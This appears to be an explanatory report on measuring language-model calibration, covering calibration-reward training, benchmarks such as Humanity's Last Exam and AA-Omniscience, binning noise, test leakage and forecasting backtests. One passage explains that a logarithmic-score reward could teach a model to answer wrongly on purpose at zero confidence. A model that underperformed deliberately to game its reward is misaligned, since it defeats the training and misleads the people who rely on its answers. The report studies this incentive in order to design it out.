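Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracts the Brier score:

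$$\text{reward} = a - (q-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The second term is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right, and the first term grows with that chance, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its probability accurately.

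Not every proper scoring rule would work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which presents RLCR as a direct replacement for the usual reward, explains that the logarithmic score could teach a model to fail on purpose because its penalties have no limit. If that score replaced the Brier score, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and reported it accurately would receive an average reward of −0.19. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, for which the reward is zero. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a model gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose.

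The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
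|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

These results are for stated confidence, which was poorly calibrated even in the pretrained model. Training with the usual reward reduced the ECE on similar questions from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model became more accurate. Its error rate matched its ECE both on those questions (37%) and on the other tasks (46%), as would happen if it claimed near-certainty about every answer. Its AUROC of 0.50 means that its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

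RLCR nearly eliminated the gap on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged. Instructions helped much less than the reward. When the researchers prompted the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the original task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A second model, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics and separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. It was less reliable on unfamiliar tasks, and running two large models costs more.

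The obstacle to well-calibrated confidence on a known task therefore seems to be the developer's choice of reward more than any technical barrier. The evidence is weaker for a general-purpose product. The ECE on other tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other. The experiment also used a far smaller model than the leading companies do, and its questions had short answers that software could check.

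### What the model reports contain

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration results in the reports on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. All nine contained results from dozens of tests of ability and safety, but none included calibration. They cite GPT-4's report as an earlier exception and say later releases did not continue the practice.

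Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer their review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The sample mixes models of different ages, including Llama 3 from 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. But the omission is hard to explain by the work involved, because most of the tests in these reports already mark each answer right or wrong, and a developer would only need to record a confidence with each answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute the gap to convention, except for long free-form answers, where researchers have yet to agree on how to define confidence or correctness.

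A report without calibration figures can still contain evidence about how a model handles uncertainty. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on invented facts, invented facts in several languages, questions with false premises, and invented details about the user's input. Another section covers MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. According to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the card treats calibration as part of honesty and defines it as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

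Anthropic's tests of factual knowledge sort responses into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These counts don't record how confident the model was in each answer, so nobody can calculate an ECE from them.

The counts can also be hard to interpret, because whether a change in them is an improvement depends on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a new model answers ten questions per hundred that the old one declined, and gets six right and four wrong. Under Kalai and colleagues' scoring, it scores two points higher than the old model at the 50% threshold and six points lower at the 75% threshold. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer the new model, while one who has to act on them immediately might prefer the old one.

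On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after it overestimated, in an exercise with scientific experts, how new a minor variation on existing work was. Here "calibrated" describes a weakness in scientific judgement, with no stated probabilities to compare with outcomes. Searching system cards for the word would therefore overstate how much calibration testing developers report.

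OpenAI has published a different kind of error rate. For the earlier GPT-5.2, it used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader with web access look for mistakes. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. The rate per response is higher because a response usually makes several claims. Neither rate can be compared with Anthropic's results on factual questions answered from memory, because Anthropic used different questions and counted abstentions separately.

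The documents also change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later to clarify how it had built some of its alignment tests and to expand on their limitations. A change log lists the revisions. Banks have the further advantage of a fixed format, the European CR9 table, which lets readers compare predicted and actual defaults across banks. For a customer to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models this way, both companies would have to use the same questions, allow the same access to web search, and count abstentions in the same way.

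## Testing whether a language model's confidence matches its accuracy

Developers publish few calibration results, so most public figures come from outside tests. Two prominent tests give models from all the major companies hard questions with short answers. Humanity's Last Exam asks the model how sure it is of each answer and calculates a calibration error. AA-Omniscience measures how often a model guesses instead of saying that it doesn't know. Readers can easily mistake this guessing rate for a calibration score.

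### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam with 2,500 public questions on subjects ranging from Biblical Hebrew to hummingbird tendons. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the exam from questions that nearly 1,000 experts submitted. About a quarter of the public questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer.

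Testers prompt the model to write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, extracts the answer and the confidence and compares the answer with the official one. If the response contains no confidence figure, o3-mini records 100%, so a model that omits the figure will look overconfident on a hard test.

The scoring program sorts the answers by confidence and cuts the list into groups of equal size, a procedure that *AssertBench* (2025) sets out step by step. It then calculates a root-mean-square (RMS) version of ECE:

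$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. The invented model in the first section had gaps of 12, 5 and 5 points, which give an ECE of 8.5 and an RMS error of 9.2.

The next table shows results from early 2025 to late November 2026. The latest results come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. In May, the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* listed the figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

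| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| Second on the leaderboard, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 |
| First on the leaderboard, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |

Companies' own accuracy figures can be higher. Anthropic reported 74.2% in November for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

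Much of the fall in calibration error since early 2025 could come from better answers alone. OpenAI's o1 gave an average confidence of 93%. A model that gave 93% for every answer and got 54.8% right would have a calibration error of 38 points, almost the same as the leader's 39. That explanation does not fit the second-ranked model, whose average confidence was at most 66.5% because it cannot be more than 20 points from its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy as the second-ranked model but must have been far more overconfident.

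A model can also get a low calibration error by hedging, even if its stated confidence barely tracks its accuracy. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced o3's stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100 and recalculated its error. The error was 36 points with random numbers and 34 with the real confidences. o3 had spread its confidence almost evenly across the scale, and it was barely more accurate when it stated high confidence. For o1, random numbers would have cut the error from 83 points to 45.

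The choice of questions inflates the error too. Phan and colleagues accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tested on it got it wrong. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 200, it would have 80% confidence and no right answers, an error of 80 points. The filtering did not use newer models, so the effect on them should be smaller, but their exam results are still weak evidence of their calibration on ordinary questions.

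Phan and colleagues also estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers. When an official answer is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right one is scored as confidently wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and retested several models. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 points to 28 on the revised questions and from 45 to 36 across the whole exam. A supervisor using the original exam would have wrongly attributed those nine points of overall error to the model.

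### The "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience

The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to see what models know without looking anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With $i$ incorrect answers, $p$ partly correct ones and $a$ abstentions,

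$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer fully correctly, including those it declined. If a model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, 5 partly correctly and 33 incorrectly, and declines 22, its hallucination rate is 33/60, or 55%.

In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its October post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

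GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is a share of the questions it did not get right, not of all its answers. If it had got 60 questions in 100 right, it would have given about 24 wrong answers. A model with a lower rate can still give less reliable answers. In the launch results of November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and Grok 4 had 64%, but Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, compared with Grok 4's 39%. Haiku therefore answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, and Grok 4 about 39%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's.

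Like Anthropic's counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the hallucination rate involves no stated probabilities, so it cannot measure calibration. Two models could both estimate exactly how likely each of their answers is to be right. If one answers only when that probability is above 90% and the other answers whenever it is above 30%, the second will have a much higher hallucination rate, although their estimates are equally accurate. AA-Omniscience's main score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile when the probability is above 50%, but the instructions don't mention that threshold. The rate therefore depends on how cautiously a model applies the phrase "better to say so", as well as on how well it can tell which of its answers are right.

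Calibration error doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model has no calibration error if it is always wrong and always states 0% confidence, and the largest possible error if it is always right but always states 0%.

Other tests define "hallucination rate" differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) divides the number of hallucinated responses by the number of responses in which the model did not abstain. If only the incorrect answers in the earlier example count as hallucinations, this formula gives 33/78, or 42%, instead of 55%. If a law required developers to publish a "hallucination rate" without specifying a formula, each developer could choose its own.

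The guessing rate still matters to users, especially if they cannot check the answer. But it should be reported with accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. Such a model would have placed fourth out of 36 when AA-Omniscience launched, under the benchmark's main score, which counts right answers minus wrong ones.

### Numbers, words and meanings

As explained in the first section, a model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities, which apply to exact words rather than their meaning. In a medical example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026), a model might give "urgent review" a 45% probability and "immediate escalation" 15%, but give them 20% and 40% when the prompt is reworded. The most likely phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their combined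 probability stays at 60%.

Dixon's method adds up the probabilities a model assigns to phrases with the same meaning. It then uses cases with known answers to convert the totals into probabilities of the underlying facts, since a total of 60% for the "urgent" phrases doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance that the case is urgent. One experiment used 200 short market commentaries, each with a manually audited label of risk-on, risk-off, mixed or unsure. The probabilities for each meaning agreed with those labels better than the percentages the same model wrote in its answers.

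A second experiment tested two small OpenAI models five times on each of 520 simulated scenarios whose true probabilities Dixon knew exactly. On 100 scenarios held out for the final test, the method recovered the true probabilities, and its margins of error were reliable. Paraphrasing usually made little difference, but the order of the evidence affected the results. The method requires access to token probabilities and a complete list of possible meanings, so it is better suited to a choice between four market conditions than to a page of legal advice.

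Users often see only words such as "likely". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could choose suitable words. The researchers built 100 simulated forecasts by combining ten levels of likelihood with ten levels of certainty about that likelihood, and gave the models 100 sample values from each. The model had to pick one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. The researchers varied the subject (floods, cancer, allergic reactions to drugs, gambling, restaurants and the northern lights) and asked each question ten times at each of ten randomness settings.

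Their score, from 0 to 1, rises when a model uses stronger terms for higher numbers and falls when it leaves terms unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always used the same term for the same input. It scored only 0.37 for certainty, and no model exceeded 0.40. The models kept using middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how much the sample values varied. An alternative measure of certainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood.

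Supplying the exact likelihood and certainty did not help, so the models seem to have difficulty choosing the words. Most of the nine were small open models, and scores were low partly because the test penalizes unused terms, even when it is sensible to avoid extreme language about cancer. Because the test also gave the models their probabilities, it measured how well they describe uncertainty, not whether they can detect their own errors.

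Testers must also decide how to score a response that admits ignorance but offers guesses. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions give the example of a model that says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The instructions count this response as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct. Another tester could reasonably treat it as two answers at 50% each.

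### A small change to the prompt

Han and colleagues also tested o3 on GSM8k, a set of simple mathematics problems. The model got 96.7% right but stated only 84% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 24 points. They then asked it to explain its confidence as well as its answer. It didn't explain its confidence, but its average confidence rose to 90% and its calibration error fell to 9 points, while its accuracy barely changed. The same request had no effect on the calibration error of o4-mini, o3-mini or o1.

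A developer that tried both prompts could therefore report either 24 or 9 points for the same model on the same questions. If every developer used the same prompt, the results would be comparable, but that prompt might suit some models better than others, and few customers would use it. Customers would learn more if developers tested several reasonable prompts and published the full range of results.

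### Bins and chance

Grouping answers into bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model states 60% confidence for half its answers and 80% for the other half, and gets 70% right in each. With a separate bin for each half, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 10 percentage points. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the ECE is zero. Merging bins can lower the measured ECE but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

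Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few answers. Take a perfectly calibrated model with 100 answers in a bin at 80% confidence. It should get 80 right, but the number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 4 \text{ points}.$$

ECE averages the size of each bin's gap regardless of direction, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. The average size of the gap is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 3.2 points.

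| Answers in each bin | Average gap of a perfect model | RMS gap of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.3 points | 8 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 4 points |
| 400 | 1.6 points | 2 points |
| 1,600 | 0.8 points | 1 point |

With ten bins of 100 answers like this one, a pass mark of 3 points would fail a perfectly calibrated model more than half the time. Chance adds less to larger errors, so a model that is actually 5 points overconfident in such a bin will show an average gap of about 5.5 points. The bias therefore inflates the measured error of the best-calibrated models most, making them harder to tell from mediocre ones.

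Testers use bins of different sizes. *AssertBench* puts 50 answers in each. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science, applies the formula from Humanity's Last Exam to 398 tasks with a bin size of 40. In a bin of 40 answers at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an RMS gap of about 6 points between confidence and accuracy. Models tend to state round numbers, so a program that sorts by confidence may split 500 answers at 95% into ten bins of 50, which adds noise for no benefit. To show how much of a result is noise, a tester can simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same stated confidences and bins, and publish its score beside the real model's.

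Repeating questions does not solve the problem. Dixon collected five responses to each of 520 scenarios from each model, 2,600 in total, but treated the scenarios as the sample because repeated answers to one question are not independent tests. Different questions are not independent tests either if the answers depend on the same misunderstanding, just as loan defaults are not independent when one recession causes many of them.

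### Leaked questions

Once a question and its answer are online, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not. Suppose a model always states 90% confidence but gets only 60% of new questions right. If it has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it will get 72% right, and its measured overconfidence will fall from 30 percentage points to 18, even though it is still overconfident by 30 points on new questions.

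Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety keep private questions to check for this, but Scale Labs does not currently report any model's results on them. Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of its questions. That sample gives a fair picture of overall performance, but with about 14 questions per topic, it is too small to judge a model on any one topic.

Keeping test questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Members of the public found errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, which outsiders cannot do with a private test. An independent body that held the questions could have experts check them without publishing them.

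### Long answers and long tasks

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers have yet to agree on what counts as correct for long free-form answers, and the choice can reverse a result. If a model states 95% confidence in a court case summary that makes 20 factual claims and gets one date wrong, it looks overconfident when the tester marks the whole summary wrong, but perfectly calibrated when the tester marks each claim. Marking each claim, however, does not penalize a summary that leaves out the ruling if all its claims are true.

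Testers can break long answers into parts. *KGHaluBench* first checks whether a response describes the right person or thing, then checks individual facts about it. This gives a more detailed error rate, but testers still have to measure the model's confidence in each fact and decide whether a wrong date matters as much as a wrong verdict.

Small errors in confidence compound over the steps of an agent task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the agent has a 99% chance of getting each one right, and any mistake ruins the result. Its chance of success is $0.99^{50}$, or 61%. If its confidence in each step is 99.5%, the implied chance of success is 78%, so an error of half a percentage point per step becomes 17 points for the whole task. An evaluator would need about 1,600 steps with known outcomes to detect the half-point error directly, even if the steps were independent.

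The tester also has to define success precisely. *TCSAlgBench* compares a model's confidence in a proof with whether that proof passes, not with whether any of several attempts does. A model with a 40% chance on each of five independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so both figures could be accurate if the question doesn't specify one attempt or five.

Many agent tasks have no clear result. If an agent stops to ask for help, for example, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded alone. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that models sometimes take actions to which they give very low probabilities, and standard calibration measures miss these actions. Testing only the final answer also misses mistakes in the reasoning that led to it.

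### Subjects, languages and updates

Calibration varies even within a single test. On *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that nearly all models were accurate and well calibrated in mathematics. The largest calibration errors came from questions designed to be unknowable. Models stated 25% confidence, consistent with guessing, but were right far more often than that.

Reliability varied similarly on AA-Omniscience. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital choosing from the overall ranking would have picked Claude 4.1 Opus over Grok 4. AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam, and the tests by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues all used only English, so none of them shows how far a Japanese hospital can trust a model's confidence.

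A model update can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. On GSM8k's simple problems, OpenAI's o1 stated 100% confidence on average, while its successor o3 stated 84% and was underconfident. A customer who had learned to discount o1's stated confidence would have been wrong to discount o3's on the same problems. Results also differ by effort setting, so Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5 at high and at minimal effort as separate entries.

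The tests also change, so a model's calibration error could rise from one version of a test to the next even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, for example, the Center for AI Safety replaced some easy questions with harder ones in a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated copy of Humanity's Last Exam.

### What testers can measure now

The measurements are most reliable when a task has one short answer or when software can check the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense put multiple-choice questions, short factual answers, mathematics and code with automated tests in this group. Testers can usually collect enough data cheaply, since about 500 independent answers given with 80% confidence are enough to detect a real gap of five percentage points between confidence and accuracy roughly four times out of five.

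A model's calibration can be tested on difficult tasks if its answers are easy to check. The proofs in *TCSAlgBench* are research-level work, but a program accepts or rejects each one, so the model's stated confidence can be compared with a definite outcome. With code, a model that says it is 90% sure its program will pass the tests may be well calibrated about that outcome but still wrong about whether the program is safe to use.

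No comparable test exists yet for a legal memo, advice on medical treatment or a week of work by an agent. Testers can check whether the memo's citations exist, whether the drug doses match a reference book and whether the agent's code runs. But these checks produce a separate probability for each part, and a model can be well calibrated on every part while its overall advice is bad.

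## Forecasts of future events as a backtest for language models

When a bank backtests its value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts, nobody can look up the results in advance. Tests with known answers lack that safeguard because a language model may have seen the questions in training. Testers can instead ask the model for the probability of a future event, such as a company filing to go public by March, and later compare its forecast with the outcome. People can still dispute what the outcome was. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Polymarket, a betting site that supplies questions to several benchmarks, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

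### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that automatically updates its questions. Every night, its software collects questions from four prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. It also generates questions from five databases of armed conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and similar records by filling in templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Every two weeks, it draws 1,000 questions and gives AI teams 24 hours to answer, which is too little time for people to do the work by hand.

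Each database question asks for eight forecasts, with horizons from seven days to ten years. In the 2024 design, half of the 1,000 questions combined two others, so a model had to judge how likely it was that both events, only one, or neither would happen. Early models did especially badly on these combined questions.

The benchmark uses the Brier score. If a market question is still open, the software compares the forecast with the crowd's latest estimate. This gives an early result, but it measures agreement with other forecasters rather than with the actual outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, now converts the scores to an index that adjusts for the difficulty of the questions. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this index is a perfect score and 50% is equivalent to an uninformed guess.

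Karger and colleagues put 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical events. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096 and the public's 0.121. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, even though it had seen the crowd's estimates on prediction-market questions.

By July 2026, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and require more judgment than the database questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

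However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and have not answered the questions given to newer systems. The institute extrapolates their performance statistically and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

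The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by testing people and AI at the same time, and it hides the professionals' forecasts so the AI systems cannot copy them. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals had beaten a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. The live comparison supports the claim that the best AI systems are now close to expert level.

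That claim concerns accuracy, and a system can match the superforecasters' Brier score while being worse calibrated, because the score combines calibration with resolution. The leading entries also differ from the models that developers sell. Cassi's system searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning. Good results for the whole system don't show that any model in it is calibrated.

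### Prophet Arena's calibration results

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration directly. Its live benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses events from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. An event such as the NBA championship has a separate yes-or-no market for each team that might win. A search program collects news, and every model receives the same news and current market prices, then states a probability for each market. The researchers discard forecasts made within three hours of the result, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning.

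They had results for 1,367 events by October 2025:

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 points | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 | 4.2 points | 0.184 |
| Grok 4 | 4.3 points | 0.189 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.0 points | 0.219 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 points | 0.197 |
| Market prices | 6.9 points | 0.187 |

OpenAI's o3 was the best calibrated of the 23 models and was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%.

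Some of this calibration may come from the market prices the models saw, but not all of it, because the models' errors were smaller than the market's. The mix of questions also affects ECE. The 1,367 events contained 72,136 markets, about 53 each, and when only one of many candidates can win, most of the markets are long shots. A forecaster can get a low ECE on long shots without knowing much. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. Someone who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others has an ECE of about one point. The second forecast is far more useful, and it has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099).

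### Overconfidence without news or market prices

Calibration was much worse in a test that withheld news and prices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that closed in October and November 2025. The models saw only the questions and the rules for deciding them. The next table groups the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated of the five.

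| Stated chance of "yes" | Questions | Average stated | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

The model's probabilities were too extreme at both ends of the scale. With 36 independent questions at about 90%, chance would typically move the result by five points, so the 21-point gap in the last row is hard to attribute to chance.

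Nel reports far larger calibration errors for the other models, up to 39.5 points for GPT-5.2, but these are probably overstated. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% for all but one question. Only 40% of the questions ended in "yes", so if those figures had all been probabilities of "yes", GPT-5.2 would have been right about 40% of the time. It was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and stated its confidence in that answer. The calculation seems to have counted a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

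Comparing each model's average confidence in its own answer with its accuracy avoids this problem. By that measure, all five models were still overconfident, by about 5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for GPT-5.2 and 16 for Qwen3-235B. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

The two studies used different models and questions, so the missing news and prices may not explain the whole difference. But Yang and colleagues found that models forecast best with both news and prices and worst with neither. A developer who tests a model with search on therefore learns little about how far to trust it with search off.

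Newer models may instead be underconfident. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions with no other information, and found that the four Claude models tended to make the same hedged predictions. On the later questions, these models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), only slightly better than the 0.216 for someone who always predicted the average frequency of "yes". Hedging is sensible for a model that knows little about a question, so it does not prove underconfidence. None of these studies covers GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unsafe to assume that the leading models of December 2026 are still overconfident.

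Most evidence on how the forecast horizon affects performance concerns accuracy. In Prophet Arena, several leading models were more accurate than the market price long before the outcome, but the market did better in the final hours because traders reacted faster to news. The longest horizons remain untested. ForecastBench's three-year forecasts from 2024 come due in 2027, and its ten-year forecasts in 2034.

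### Leaks in backtests on past events

To avoid waiting for outcomes, many researchers ask models about events that have already happened and tell them to forecast as if from an earlier date. They call this a backtest, but a bank's backtest uses forecasts the bank made before the outcomes were known. A model that forecasts afterwards may have learned the outcome in any of several ways.

Search tools can leak the outcome of a forecast question even when the tester limits them to old pages. Websites update articles without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to the months before the announcement. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize. Search rankings can also reflect later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic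 prominently ranked the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only later. Testers can reduce these leaks by searching a fixed archive with reliable dates, although a simpler search tool may find less.

Training cut-off dates are unreliable too, because developers publish them to warn users about outdated answers, not to separate training data from test data. GPT-4o had an official cut-off of October 2023 and responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that month. This could have been a guess, since the press had already discussed such a meeting. The release date is a safer limit, because a model cannot have been trained on events after its release unless the developer updates it.

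Li and colleagues list cut-offs after 30 June 2025 for three of the four Claude models they tested, but they assumed that none of the models could know the outcomes of questions that resolved from that date onwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cut-off was January 2026, yet it did no better than Opus 4.1, whose cut-off was March 2025, so any memorised outcomes do not seem to have helped it much.

The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a tester in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known. A model that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because a "yes" could not have been known until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another allowed this kind of deduction. Testers can prevent it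 by using only questions that would be settled by the test date whatever the answer.

Questions written from news reports have another bias, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. One data set asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

Telling the model to ignore what it learned after the chosen day does not solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge date from after that day. Leaks make a model look more accurate and so hide overconfidence, which means a developer could pass a calibration test because of them without intending to cheat.

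### Slow results and shared shocks

Live questions prevent most of these leaks, but their results arrive slowly. A system appears on ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submission. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that even then, the resolved questions are mostly those with short horizons. The best system that Metaculus entered in its own spring 2026 tournament used GPT-5.1, and by September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. A regulator who waited a year for results would often be judging a model that few customers still used. The developer could run the old and new versions on the same open questions, but a good record for the old version would not show that the new one forecasts as well. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 forecast slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1.

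Outcomes also depend on each other, like loan defaults in a recession. One presidential election can affect hundreds of questions about taxes, trade and student loans. Suppose a model gives 80% to each of 1,000 events and is perfectly calibrated. If the outcomes are independent, the share that happens will have a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With a correlation of only 0.02 between each pair, it becomes

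$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2}{1000}\,\bigl(1+999\times 0.02\bigr)}\approx 5.8\text{ points},$$

as if the tester had asked only 48 independent questions. Asking more questions about the same months barely helps, so testers need several separate periods, which takes more time. Nel's 300 questions all closed within 46 days.

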